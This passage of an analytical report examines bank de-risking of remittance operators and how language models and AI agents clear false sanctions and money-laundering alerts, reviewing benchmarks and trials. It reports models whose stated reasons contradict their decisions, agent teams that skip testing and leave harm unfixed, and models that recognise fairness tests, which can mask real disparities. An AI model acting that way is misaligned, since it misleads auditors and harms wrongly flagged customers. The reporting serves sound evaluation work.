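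In 2013, the year of Barclays' letter, a UN food security unit published a study of families receiving remittances in Puntland and Somaliland. Its lead author had unprecedented access to Dahabshiil's data, according to Britain's Research Excellence Framework, which assesses university research. Another survey of the same families two years later could have measured what changed.

### Why did remittances keep growing?

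Remittance totals rose, which is the strongest evidence against a large effect from the loss of banking services. Somalia's central bank recorded $1.30 billion in remittances in 2018 and $2.18 billion in 2023, after a decade in which banks in several rich countries dropped Somali operators. Haiti's central bank recorded $3.28 billion in 2023 and $3.63 billion in the year to September 2024, AyiboPost reports. Transfers to poor countries as a whole also grew over this period.

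New firms have replaced some of what was lost. Mohamed suggests that digital services may explain the fall in prices from Sweden and Australia to Somalia. Wamuswa reports in *Fintech surpasses Sh20b in cross-border transfers* that Upesi, a digital company in Kenya, has handled more than 20 billion shillings (about $150 million) in cross-border transfers since it began. In Somalia, customers of a closed operator could often go to a surviving one that knew their community.

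These totals rule out a collapse, but they could hide a smaller decline. Suppose Norway and Canada together send 10 percent of Somalia's remittances. If remittances from those two countries fell by 8 percent, the total would fall by only 0.8 percent, too little to notice in a year like 2021, when the recorded total rose by 29 percent. Some of that growth may also come from better counting, as the central bank has become more involved in supervising operators.

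Growth in remittances can even be a sign that migrants are less secure. The Miami Herald reports that International Monetary Fund staff thought Haitians might be sending more because they expected changes in migration policy. A migrant who fears deportation may send her savings home while she still can, which raises the national total.

Annual totals also don't show delays or dependence on a single operator. A transfer that arrives three weeks late counts the same as one that arrives on time, even if rent was due in the meantime. If three of four operators close and all their customers move to the fourth, the total stays the same, but every family then depends on one company's bank account. In October 2013, Somalis in Britain came close to relying on a single operator.

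### Does exclusion move money out of sight?

Critics of de-risking often argue that it defeats its own purpose because people turn to channels that authorities can't monitor. Whether that is true depends on whether operators or senders change how they move money. An operator that loses its bank account can still keep records of its customers, but a sender who switches to an unregistered broker may leave no record.

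| What happens after a closure | What authorities can still see | Evidence that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| A small operator becomes an agent of a larger one | Customer records and the larger firm's bank payments | Industry bodies' reports to the working group |
| An operator hides its business from its bank | What looks like an ordinary company account | The same reports |
| An operator carries cash abroad | Customer records, and customs declarations if the courier makes them | KlickEx's own account; Mohamed's description of Somali operators |
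| A sender switches to an unregistered broker | Little or nothing | Some governments' replies to a Commonwealth survey |

The first change may improve oversight if the larger firm has better controls. The evidence for cash couriers is the most direct, because KlickEx described its own practice. Using couriers is also a change for Somali operators, which previously rarely moved physical cash, according to the Rift Valley Institute. Mohamed writes that operators without bank accounts now do so, and that this raises their costs and slows delivery.

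There is little evidence about what happened to senders. A Commonwealth researcher told Euromoney that countries on every continent where the Commonwealth has members had reported a rise in informal flows because of anti-money-laundering rules, and that the problem was particularly big in sub-Saharan Africa. But these reports are officials' impressions, and only ten African countries replied to the survey. Unregistered transfers are hard to count, so it is unclear how officials could know that they had risen or that account closures were the cause.

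Price studies also can't separate changes in how much money migrants send from changes in how they send it. Research that Mohamed reviews found that when the cost of sending $200 fell by 1 percent, recorded remittances rose by about 1.6 percent. Some of that increase could be new money for families, and some could be money that brokers used to carry. When closures make formal transfers more expensive, recorded remittances could fall because families receive less or because brokers carry more of the money.

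In Somalia the distinction between formal and informal remittances is blurred. Mohamed explains that licensed operators in the West rely on hawala networks in Dubai, East Africa and Somalia to pay recipients, with or without a bank account. When an operator loses its account, the hawala part of the route stays the same, but the bank payment between the sending country and Dubai disappears. That payment was the part that investigators in Britain or the United States could most easily trace.

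The claim is therefore fairly well supported for how operators settle their debts, but mostly unproven for how migrants choose to send money. FinCEN's order for the Minneapolis area may provide better data on settlement because it includes questions about cash couriers, although only for larger transfers. To learn how migrants choose, researchers would need to ask senders which service they used before their operator closed and which they use now, and give them good reason to believe that honest answers won't reach the immigration authorities.

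## How well do language models and AI agents clear false alerts?

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can clear many false name matches that fuzzy matching can't. But in the most relevant public test on personal names, they cleared about 2 percent of the people who were on a sanctions list. There is less evidence about AI agents that investigate suspicious payments, because the published trials mostly use simulated data or measure how often an agent agrees with a firm's analysts.

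### The Federal Reserve staff study

Two members of the Federal Reserve's staff, Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, compared eight language models with standard fuzzy matching. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from the American sanctions lists and prepared four comparisons for each, 2,756 in all. Their invented example shows the four types:

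| Case type | Compared with "ABC International Ltd." | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clear positive | ABC International Ltd. | Same |
| Positive close match | ABC Int'l Limited | Same |
| Negative close match | A&C International LLC | Different |
| Clear negative | Main Street Bank | Different |

The researchers tested eight models, one larger and one smaller from each of the Claude, Llama, Mistral and Nova families. Each model scored every pair from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the results over match thresholds from 80 to 95. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not one of the eight, helped to write the close matches.

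The main comparison was with a strong form of fuzzy matching, which standardises abbreviations such as "Ltd" and then chooses among several formulas. The larger models still produced 92 percent fewer false positives and found 11 percent more of the true matches. The smaller models cut false positives by 80 percent and improved detection about as much as the larger ones.

Fuzzy matching gave similar scores to true and false variants of a listed name, such as "Mellat Ins. Co." (true) and "Mellot Insurance Corp." (false) for Mellat Insurance Company. The language models' scores clustered near 0 or 100, so moving the threshold barely changed their results. A firm using them would face less of a trade-off between missing listed names and stopping innocent ones.

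However, the larger models were roughly 26,000 times slower than the fuzzy methods. They took an average of three minutes to make 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy methods took about seven milliseconds.

### Sending only uncertain cases to a model

Allen and Hatfield reduced the delay with a cascade, in which cheap checks settle the easy cases and a language model handles the rest:

1. If the two names are identical, the system reports a match.
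2. Otherwise it calculates a fuzzy score. Below 45 it reports no match, and above 98 it reports a match.
3. If the score falls between those limits, a language model compares the names.

The cascade cut the larger models' average time for 400 comparisons by 45 percent, from 180 seconds to 99, with no loss of accuracy. With the fastest larger model, the cascade took 49 seconds.

The saving could be much bigger in practice, because half the pairs in this test were close matches by design. Suppose a firm compares one customer with 7,000 list entries, and a model takes 0.45 seconds per comparison. The customer would wait about 53 minutes if the model made every comparison in sequence. If the cascade passed only five entries to the model, the wait would be just over two seconds, which is short enough for most remittances.

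A cascade does little by itself for someone with a name close to a listed one. Abdi Hassan Ali, the brother in Somalia from the earlier example, scores about 84 against Abdi Hussein Ali on this fuzzy scale. That falls between the limits of 45 and 98, so his case would go to the model, and whether he gets his money promptly depends on how well the model handles Somali names. The researchers chose those limits from results on their own data, so a firm with different customers would need to set its own.

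### Why the 92 percent doesn't apply to family remittances

Allen and Hatfield left out the names of individuals because the American lists contain many phonetic transliterations of personal names, which they considered beyond the scope of their study. Their test strings came from only ten countries, chosen because the researchers could check the names and addresses themselves: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, New Zealand, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. But they note that the most common origin languages on the lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi.

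The study therefore did not test the matches that usually stop family remittances, such as one Somali man's name against another's. Company names are also easier to match in one respect, because a model can learn that "Ltd" means "Limited", whereas it can't use general knowledge to determine whether two records for "Abdi Hassan Ali" refer to the same man.

The result has nevertheless circulated as a finding about sanctions screening in general. For instance, KPMG's *Financial Crime Fall 2025* (2025) uses it to suggest that machine learning can dramatically improve sanctions screening when firms govern it well.

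### Tests on personal names

The largest public test that includes people is *OpenSanctions Pairs*, with 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists and similar sources. About 38 percent of the pairs compare one person with another. In the test samples, the rule-based matcher that OpenSanctions had used wrongly linked about 62 percent of the pairs of records that did not match, while GPT-4o wrongly linked about 4 percent. GPT-4o missed 0.9 percent of the true matches, slightly more than the 0.5 percent the rule-based matcher missed.

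Names alone are not enough to tell people apart. For example, two men called Khalid Mehmood are both on Pakistan's list of proscribed people, and the rule-based matcher gave them a match score of 0.98 out of 1. Only their fathers' names, addresses and national identity numbers show that they are different men. A model can use such details, but remittances come with few of them.

Newer models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.5, released more than a year after GPT-4o, made fewer false matches but missed about 8 percent of the true ones. The models mostly erred on names written in different scripts and on small discrepancies, such as dates one day apart. Because 94 percent of the records had their main name in Latin letters and only 0.1 percent in Arabic script, a high overall score is weak evidence that a model handles Arabic names well.

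Huyut tested three open models from 2026 on personal names only, using the invented customers described earlier. For each alert, the models received a bank policy, the customer's name, birth date and nationality, and the full list entry, and had to clear or escalate the alert. The table compares them with a rule that cleared an alert only if the birth dates conflicted.

| Method | Innocent customers escalated, of 1,653 | Listed people cleared, of 1,097 | Most common cause of wrong clearances |
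|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date rule | 298 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 206 | 21 | Treated small date differences as conflicts |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 86 | 24 | Cleared alerts despite its own correct assessment |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7 | 17 | Treated variants of a name as different names |

The 298 customers whom the rule could not clear shared a listed person's birth date, so a model had to rely on their names. It would have to do much the same for a recipient with no recorded birth date. Gemma's result suggests that a model could release many payments to such recipients without anyone having to call the sender. But the same kind of judgement about names also led Gemma to clear some listed people, accounting for 11 of its 17 wrong clearances.

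In Huyut's first analysis, all three models passed the safety test he had set in advance, which required confidence that a model's miss rate was no more than 2 percentage points above the rule's. He then discovered that he had accidentally given 21 listed people birth dates that conflicted with the list, which made the rule look worse than it was. Once he excluded those people, as in the table's third column, the rule missed nobody and no model passed.

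He suggests, but did not test, having ordinary software compare the dates and a model judge only the names. A second check could catch cases like Qwen's, where the model's decision contradicted its stated reasons. He also recommends that staff review a sample of the alerts a model clears, because any listed person the model missed would be among them.

In tests on Indian names, a small model trained for the task matched names more accurately than GPT-4o. *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution* (Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil, 2026) used 50,000 pairs of names from identity checks at Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports company. Edit distance classified 57.4 percent of the pairs correctly and GPT-4o 85.4 percent. The small model, Llama 3 8B, reached 99 percent after being trained first to divide Indian names into their parts and then to match them. It learned, for example, that Subham and Shubham are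 spellings of one name but Vipin and Bipin are different names. It answered 99 percent of requests within 0.12 seconds.

Dream11's task was easier than sanctions screening in one way, because it compared names from identity records that a customer had presented as her own. Most mismatches were therefore probably variants or errors. Sanctions screening compares a customer's name with the names of thousands of strangers, some of whom share it exactly.

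Results can also change with the script the names are written in. Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, gave models 601 pairs of names that belonged to the same person, such as a birth name and a pseudonym. When the researchers asked in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1 percent of the pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5 percent in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi. Gemma-2-2b accepted 92 percent of the matching Devanagari pairs, but also about three quarters of the pairs that belonged to different people.

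These are small, old models, and recognising a pseudonym is harder than recognising a variant spelling. In the study, adding a fixed amount to Qwen's score raised its average accuracy on matching and non-matching Devanagari pairs from 53 to 88 percent. Much of the error therefore came from a badly placed threshold, and a bank that sets one threshold using English names could get very different error rates in other scripts.

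No public test appears to cover Somali names or Spanish names with two surnames. Some of the Arabic names in Huyut's test are also Somali names, but he used Turkish spellings, and Somali has its own, such as Maxamed for Mohamed.

### What an investigating agent does

An agent goes further than comparing two names, because it can look things up and choose its next step. Suppose the hotel cleaner in Chicago sends a second funeral collection to Ghana and her bank's monitoring software raises an alert. Designs differ, but an agent that used all the common steps would work like this:

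1. It collects the records: the rule that raised the alert, her recent payments, her customer profile, earlier alerts and the bank's policy.
2. It compares identifiers, such as names, birth dates, nationalities, addresses and document numbers, to check whether she or the recipient is on a watchlist.
3. It traces the money to see who paid her, who received the total and whether those accounts have other links.
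4. It searches the news for reports of crime involving the same people.
5. It writes a reason for its conclusion, with references to the records it used.
6. It recommends that the bank dismiss the alert, monitor the account or escalate the case.

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, add safeguards to the last two steps. Their system must list missing evidence and evidence against its conclusion. It then changes a fact, such as by removing a payment to a high-risk account, and checks whether the recommendation and the reason change accordingly. If the system still cites the payment after its removal, the written reason was not a faithful account of the decision.

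How much an agent can help the cleaner depends largely on what the bank wrote down the first time. If an analyst recorded in March that the money was for a funeral, an agent could find that note in seconds and save the cleaner a phone call. Without such a note, the agent can report that the bank's files contain no explanation.

The news search has a similar weakness. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an agent that retrieves ten search results for a name. It scores how likely each page is to be about a person of that name, how negative the description is, and how risky the activity is. A model then combines these into a single score from 0 to 1. The average score was between 0.73 and 0.86 for people under American sanctions, depending on the model, but at most 0.03 for people with clean records.

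However, the clean group consisted of prolific computer scientists, whose own work probably fills their search results. The cleaner may have no online presence, and a search for her name would then mainly find other people. The first question would not reliably exclude these people, because a page about a criminal who shares her name does describe "a person named" that. The researchers acknowledge that common names remain difficult and that their agent reads only English sources.

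OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes matching people by their life stories as promising, much as friends identify a "Stephen" by his old school rather than his tax number. This should work well for politicians and businesspeople, but less well for people with no written record of their lives, such as a retired farmer in Ghana.

### Trials of agents on alerts

Hong Kong's banking supervisor says AI is embedded in many institutions' monitoring and investigations (HKMA, 2026). A-Team Insight's *FIS and Anthropic Target AML Investigations with Agentic AI* reports that BMO and Amalgamated Bank are among the first to work with an agent from the banking software company FIS and the AI company Anthropic. The agent gathers evidence and ranks cases for human investigators.

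The most informative trial with real customers comes from TikTok Pay, a payment service. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent called ARIA on 11,846 possible watchlist matches, of which 156 were real. When ARIA is unsure, it asks a compliance expert and stores the answer for later cases. The counts below are calculated from the paper's reported rates for GPT-4o without ARIA and for ARIA with two amounts of expert help.

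| Questions to experts | Real matches found, of 156 | False matches not cleared, of 11,690 |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o alone) | 110 | 4,046 |
| 1,000 | 139 | 2,308 |
| 3,121 (no limit) | 147 | 1,386 |

Even with unlimited help, ARIA missed nine real matches and failed to clear 1,386 people who were not on a watchlist, so about nine in ten of the cases it labelled as matches were wrong. But it cleared more than 10,000 false matches and took 0.41 minutes per case, compared with 12 for a human expert. An innocent customer it cleared could have got an answer much sooner.

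He and colleagues list the human experts as 100 percent correct, which suggests that their own decisions were the benchmark. If an expert had wrongly matched a customer with someone on a watchlist, clearing that customer would have counted as an error for ARIA. GPT-4o is also an old model, so a current one might need less help.

In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, analysts confirmed 89 percent of the alerts from the money mule system described earlier, compared with 61 percent of those from the rules it was tested against. This is a large improvement, but a conventional machine learning model chose which customers to flag, and the language model only wrote explanations of why they looked suspicious. The three analysts said these explanations made their reviews easier, but the explanations could also have made them more likely to confirm the alerts.

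Hawk's *Agentic AI for AML Investigations* describes a trial in which the payment company Alviere ran Hawk's agent on three months of old monitoring alerts from four business lines. The agent recommended closing 98 percent of the alerts that Alviere's analysts had considered false, and escalated every alert they had confirmed. Hawk doesn't give the number of alerts.

The agent also flagged 13 cases that Hawk describes as missed risks. In one, a $500 transfer led to an account that took in cash and sent money to several places, including Mexico. Hawk believes this was a laundering network, and it could be, but someone who collects cash from neighbours and sends it to their families would produce part of the same pattern. Hawk reports no investigation or court outcome that would settle the question.

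The academic results for monitoring alerts are weaker. On simulated data, Torres and colleagues' system achieved an F1 score of 0.62 for its decisions to escalate. If it wrongly escalated as many cases as it missed, about 38 percent of its escalations would be wrong, and it would miss about 38 percent of the cases it should have escalated. Yet 98 percent of its citations were valid, so an agent can write a well-referenced report and still reach the wrong conclusion.

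In Project Hertha, the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England tested ways to detect crime patterns in simulated retail payments. The project tested detection, so it doesn't show how well an agent would clear the resulting alerts.

### What would a convincing test need?

Agreement with past analysts is a poor measure of how well an agent clears alerts, because the analysts may have been wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 old alerts involved real crime and the analysts caught 10 of them. An agent that copied every decision would score 100 percent despite missing the other 10, while an agent that caught all 20 would be marked wrong on those 10.

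A better test would use verified outcomes. This is feasible for sanctions alerts, because identity documents can show whether a customer is the listed person, and researchers can add invented customers whose identities they know. Laundering is harder to verify. *AMLBench* (2026) tests agents on tracing stolen or laundered cryptocurrency in real incidents, where the payments are on a public ledger. Family remittances leave no public record, so a bank would have to combine confirmed criminal cases with a random sample of alerts that it investigates fully. The investigators should not see the agent's recommendation before they decide.

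The test also needs enough listed people to measure misses. If a model clears none of n listed people, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95 percent confidence level. With 150 listed people, the true rate could be as high as about 2 percent even if the model missed no one. To show that the rate is below 0.5 percent, the bank would need about 600 listed people and no misses, and about 600 more for each naming tradition it wants to check separately.

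Results by group matter because a model can treat a payer's name as evidence of where money came from. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents for mortgage lending, added deposits that differed only in the payer's name to bank statements and asked models which ones might have come from abroad. On average, models labelled deposits as foreign 64.9 percentage points more often when the payer's invented company name was translated from English into another language. A specialised agent system reduced this gap for one model, Gemini, from 88 points to 60. The test did not cover AML screening, but an AML agent that makes the same assumption could mistake a migrant's local wages for money from abroad.

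Few studies report what a bank would need to know to run these systems. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 18 sources on fraud and investigation. None gave a clear time or cost per decision, or checked whether a model's stated confidence matched how often it was right. That check matters particularly for an agent like ARIA, which requests help only when its stated confidence is moderate or low.

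For remittances, the most useful next step would be to repeat Huyut's test without the customers' birth dates, using Somali, South Asian and Spanish names as well as Turkish spellings. Researchers could also let the model ask for one more piece of information, as an analyst would, and count how many innocent recipients it cleared with and without the answer.

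## What changes when AI agents investigate and decide?

AI agents make investigations much cheaper and faster, even if they are only as accurate as human analysts. That could keep many small accounts open, but it also lets a bank investigate the same customer far more often.

### Cheaper reviews and the cleaner's account

In the earlier example, the hotel cleaner's account earned the bank $60 a year, but reviewing three alerts at $25 each helped make it unprofitable. If an AI agent reviews each alert for $1, the bank makes $47 a year and has no financial reason to close the account.

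But at $1 a review, the bank can also afford to lower its thresholds and keep rules it would otherwise have switched off. Suppose the cleaner now gets 40 alerts a year. The longer record of alerts may also make the bank fear a larger fine, so the expected penalty rises from $10 to $30. (All these figures are invented.)

| Case | Revenue | Reviews | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
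| Three alerts at $25 | $60 | $75 | $10 | −$25 |
| Three alerts at $1 | $60 | $3 | $10 | +$47 |
| 40 alerts at $1 | $60 | $40 | $10 | +$10 |
| Three alerts at $1, higher penalty | $60 | $3 | $30 | +$27 |
| 40 alerts at $1, higher penalty | $60 | $40 | $30 | −$10 |

Neither the extra alerts nor the higher penalty would close the account alone, but together they would.

There seems to be no public evidence yet that banks raise more alerts when reviews get cheaper, so the last row is a guess about their behaviour. Vendors are, however, extending agents to more kinds of alert. Nasdaq Verafin (2026), which sells financial crime software, announced in June that more than 650 institutions had adopted its agents and that its sanctions agent had cut review work by up to 90 percent. The company planned to start its next agent on cash structuring alerts and later extend it to unusual international activity,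 which would include many remittance alerts.

### How agents could reduce exclusion

The clearest gain is speed. RegTech Analyst's *AI agents drive automation in financial crime compliance* reports that an agent at Valley National Bank in the United States handles about 65 percent of reviews of possible sanctions matches in real time. It gives no error rates, and the figure appears to come from the vendor. Still, if a payment clears in seconds, the customer may never learn that her father's name resembled one on a sanctions list.

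An agent could also request missing information immediately. If a transfer to Somalia lacks the recipient's date of birth, the agent could text the sender in Somali on a Sunday night and release the money when he replies. Birth dates cleared 82 percent of the innocent customers in Huyut's test, so asking for them could help many people. This is an inference, because the trials described earlier did not let agents question customers.

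It also depends on the agent's instructions. The default prompt in *OpenSanctions Pairs* instructs the model not to treat missing data as evidence of a difference, and to treat two records as the same entity unless they contradict each other. That may work well for merging databases. But when a remittance record gives only the recipient's name, it contains nothing that could contradict the details of a listed person with the same name, so a false match would stand. An agent screening remittances needs to be able to ask for more information, as well as to decide that two records match or don't.

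AI agents could also help by reading explanations in the family's own language. An agent might clear an alert after reading a pastor's letter in Twi, when an analyst who can't read Twi would escalate it. There is little evidence on this yet, and the weak results for Indian names in Devanagari script are a reason for caution.

Cheaper reviews alone are not enough to make keeping a money transfer operator worthwhile for a bank. In the earlier example, a bank lost $40,000 a year by keeping an operator, mainly because it risked losing its correspondent bank. If agents cut the cost of monitoring from $20,000 to $2,000, the bank still loses $22,000 a year. But suppose the agents also produce a clear record of how the operator checked each sender, and this reassures the correspondent bank enough to halve the risk that it leaves. That is worth another $25,000 a year, so the bank makes $3,000 a year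 by keeping the operator. No bank appears to have reported using agents this way yet.

### Can reviewers rely on the written reasons?

An agent can give a reason for every decision in the same format. An auditor can also rerun a case with one fact changed, which is impossible with an analyst who has forgotten the case. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this advantage to audit a system that monitors Bitcoin payments. One agent gathers evidence, another finds relevant regulations, and a language model acting as judge gives a verdict with reasons. Another check cancels the verdict if the cited regulations don't support it. Separately, a fixed rule flags any payment linked to a wallet with a risk score of at least 0.90.

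The researchers switched parts of the system on and off across 120 cases. The fixed rule accounted for about 94 percent of the system's tendency to flag payments. The language model added flags only in a comparison group of lawful payments, and the further check cancelled most of those flags. An analyst who read the model's reasons would therefore have learned little about why the system flagged a payment.

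The verdicts of the system's model, Llama 3.1 8B, were also easily swayed by the risk score it was given. Changing only that score from 0.10 to 0.90 changed the verdict in nearly every case. In a test where readable facts contradicted the score, the model followed the score 96 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for a larger Llama model. The smaller model often quoted regulations that did not apply, and the system's citation check accepted them because the quoted words were real. These are old models, and a newer one might do better, but the larger model also followed the score when the facts were anonymous numbers it couldn't interpret.

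Human reviewers who are supposed to catch such mistakes may miss them, because people tend to rely too much on automated advice (automation bias). In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra effort. At a bank, approving a drafted escalation might take one click, while overruling it requires a written justification. If so, analysts would let more false alerts stand, though the experiment did not test this.

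Experts may be less prone to automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to automated advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. The evidence for it was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks that matched their real work. Compliance analysts are experts in this sense, but those hurrying through a long queue of alerts may behave more like non-experts.

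OCBC's developers took precautions against this in the money mule system described in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*. The system's language model may cite only evidence that contributed to the risk score, staff periodically review its explanations for discriminatory framing, and the bank does not treat these explanations as an independent reason to act against a customer.

### When many banks make the same mistake

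A customer whom one bank wrongly rejects can usually try another, but this is less likely to help if the banks use the same model. Suppose four banks each wrongly reject 5 percent of lawful applicants. All four would reject about one lawful applicant in 160,000 if their errors were independent, but one in 20 if their errors were identical.

Adoption is already concentrated. Besides Nasdaq Verafin's 650 institutions, more banks may soon use the FIS and Anthropic agent described earlier, which is due for a broader release (O'Donoghue, 2026, *Anthropic and FIS to launch Financial Crimes AI Agent*).

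Using models from different vendors only partly reduces the risk of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

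Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, about 20 percent got none. This shows how far similar judgements can narrow people's options, but the 20 percent is not an error rate, because some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job. Banks also differ from the simulated firms because they have no fixed number of places for customers.

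The same problem limits automated second opinions. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. The usual formula for this is:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of agents and r is the correlation between their errors, which was about 0.68. With two agents, the result is 1.19, so a second check by the same model would add about a fifth of what an independent check adds. A check by another company's model may not be much better. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Clearing alerts is a different task, and nobody seems to have measured shared errors on it.

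One advantage of sharing a model is that the vendor can correct an error, such as an agent mistaking funeral collections for money laundering, at hundreds of banks at once. But somebody has to discover the error first, and a customer whom every bank treats the same way has less reason to suspect a mistake.

### How suspicion could spread

American banks may already share alerts and closure decisions in real time, and agents could make this routine. Nasdaq Verafin plans to let its agent for enhanced customer checks compare data on high-risk customers across the company's network of institutions. The danger, as with the closure over the funeral collections, is that one bank's suspicion will be mistaken for the separate suspicions of several banks.

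Suppose one customer in 1,000 is a money launderer, and a bank is ten times as likely to close a launderer's account as a lawful customer's. One closure raises the probability that the customer is a launderer from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. A second, independent closure would raise it to 9 percent, and a third to 50 percent. But if the second and third banks closed their accounts only because the first bank had, the probability is still about 1 percent. An agent that sees three closures without the reasons for them can't tell whether the probability is 1 percent or 50 percent.

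Chaughule and colleagues' results suggest that another bank's "high risk" label could influence an agent as strongly as a risk score does. Hiding the label only at the last step might not be enough. When the researchers hid the score from the judge, the evidence still partly revealed it, because the agent that gathered the evidence had seen the score and, for example, the number of times it looked up wallets differed with it. A bank that wants an independent view would need to hide the label from the investigating agent as well.

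News searches can also cast suspicion on the wrong person, because they can confuse people who share a name. Chernakov and colleagues' agent also gives an old story as much weight as a recent one. If a bank recorded the result as a fact about its customer and shared it, a stranger's arrest could count against her at banks that had never searched for her name. There seems to be no public case of this, but each step is possible with current tools. Storing the article with the record, along with the details that link it to the customer, would give the next bank a chance to notice the mistake.

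### Do language models treat names differently?

Removing nationality from a case file does not hide a customer's origin. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) found that models inferred the ethnicity of American voters with up to 84.7 percent accuracy, compared with 68.2 percent for a standard method based on surnames and addresses. A model could therefore use origin in a decision, although this finding does not show that models do so.

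The largest recent test found little sign that models treat people differently because of their names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and medical emergencies, changing only the person's name. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white ones, and women's names with men's. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. However, they used only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision, and the test could have missed small differences in how models ranked loan applicants.

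*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with four models. There were small differences in some hiring tests, where white men's names got the lowest scores.

*MortarBench*, the mortgage test described earlier, suggests the opposite, and its results for personal names resemble those for company names. When asked which deposits "could be of foreign origin", its seven models listed 15.7 percent of those from people with English names and 74 percent of those from people with other names. They listed 92.4 percent when the names were in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, but 52.9 percent when the same names were in Latin letters. The test used only ten personal names per language, and the words "could be" encourage models to include doubtful cases.

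These results are compatible because names were useful evidence in only one of the tests. An applicant's name is irrelevant to whether she can repay a loan, and the models mostly ignored it. In *MortarBench*, the name was almost the only clue to where the money came from. AML agents often face questions where a name is also a clue, such as whether a recipient is the person on a watchlist or whether a customer has ties to a high-risk country. The reassuring results on loans may therefore not carry over to remittances, though no study seems to have tested this directly.

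The word "hawala" can also affect which deposits a model selects. *MortarBench* put the names of hawala and similar systems on deposits, then asked models questions that had nothing to do with foreign payments. Gemini selected these deposits 23 percentage points more often than deposits from foreign payment services such as M-Pesa, while Claude selected them 7 points less often. The same customer might therefore look more suspicious at one bank than at another because the banks use different models.

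A bank could easily miss such differences in its own tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank applications that were identical except for the name, or except for a hobby, the models ranked every candidate equally. When asked, the models usually recognised the exercise as a fairness test. A bank that tests its agent in an equally obvious way may find no disparity, but that result may be weak evidence of how the agent handles real cases. Vohra and Ravikiran recommend using several test formats and planting a known disparity to check that the test can detect it.

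Unequal treatment can also occur before a decision. *AgentFairBench* records whether a model asks for more information before it decides. An agent might approve Mohamed and Michael equally often but ask Mohamed for a payslip twice as often, and a test that counted only approvals would miss the difference.

### Teams of agents

Banks may divide an investigation among several agents, with one collecting records, another comparing names, a third searching the news and a fourth writing the report. The best evidence on how such a team might behave comes from other kinds of work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents on two software projects and ten consulting proposals.

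In one project, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team of nine agents built the software than when one agent did. In the other project, a news recommender, the model's safety score was only 3 points lower in a team.

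Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system and less likely to fix harm when they noticed it. Some treated fixing it as another agent's job. These habits explained most of the gap in the sepsis project but less of it in the other project. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to appoint one agent as safety lead, with the power to change anyone's work, and to give the whole team a written safety document.

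In a compliance team, each agent could likewise do its own part well while none checked whether the cleaner's explanation in March already accounted for the new alert. This is only an analogy, since the study used no AML cases and tested only Claude models. The remedy could also backfire, because a safety lead whose instructions mention only missed crime will probably make the team more suspicious of customers. To protect customers, the instructions would also have to count wrongful account closures as failures.

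### What decides whether exclusion falls?

AI agents can lower the bank's cost of false alerts while raising the customer's. Suppose, as before, that each alert costs the cleaner $10 in delay and phone calls. Under the old system, three alerts cost the bank $75 and her $30. With 40 alerts at $1 each, the bank's cost falls to $40 and hers rises to $400. But if the agent settles 38 of them from the bank's records without contacting her, she loses only $20. Her cost therefore depends on how many alerts reach her. Making the bank pay her $10 for each needless contact would encourage it to drop bad rules, but it could also encourage the bank to close her account, unless doing so also cost it money.

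The agent's incentives matter in a similar way. If its developers penalise it for missed crimes and for false escalations, it does best to escalate when:

probability of crime > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose an AI agent receives a penalty of 1,000 for missing a crime and 1 for escalating a lawful case. To minimize its expected penalty, it should escalate any case with more than a 0.1 percent chance of crime. If the penalty for escalating a lawful case rises to 20, the threshold rises to about 2 percent. If there is no such penalty, the agent has no reason to clear anyone.

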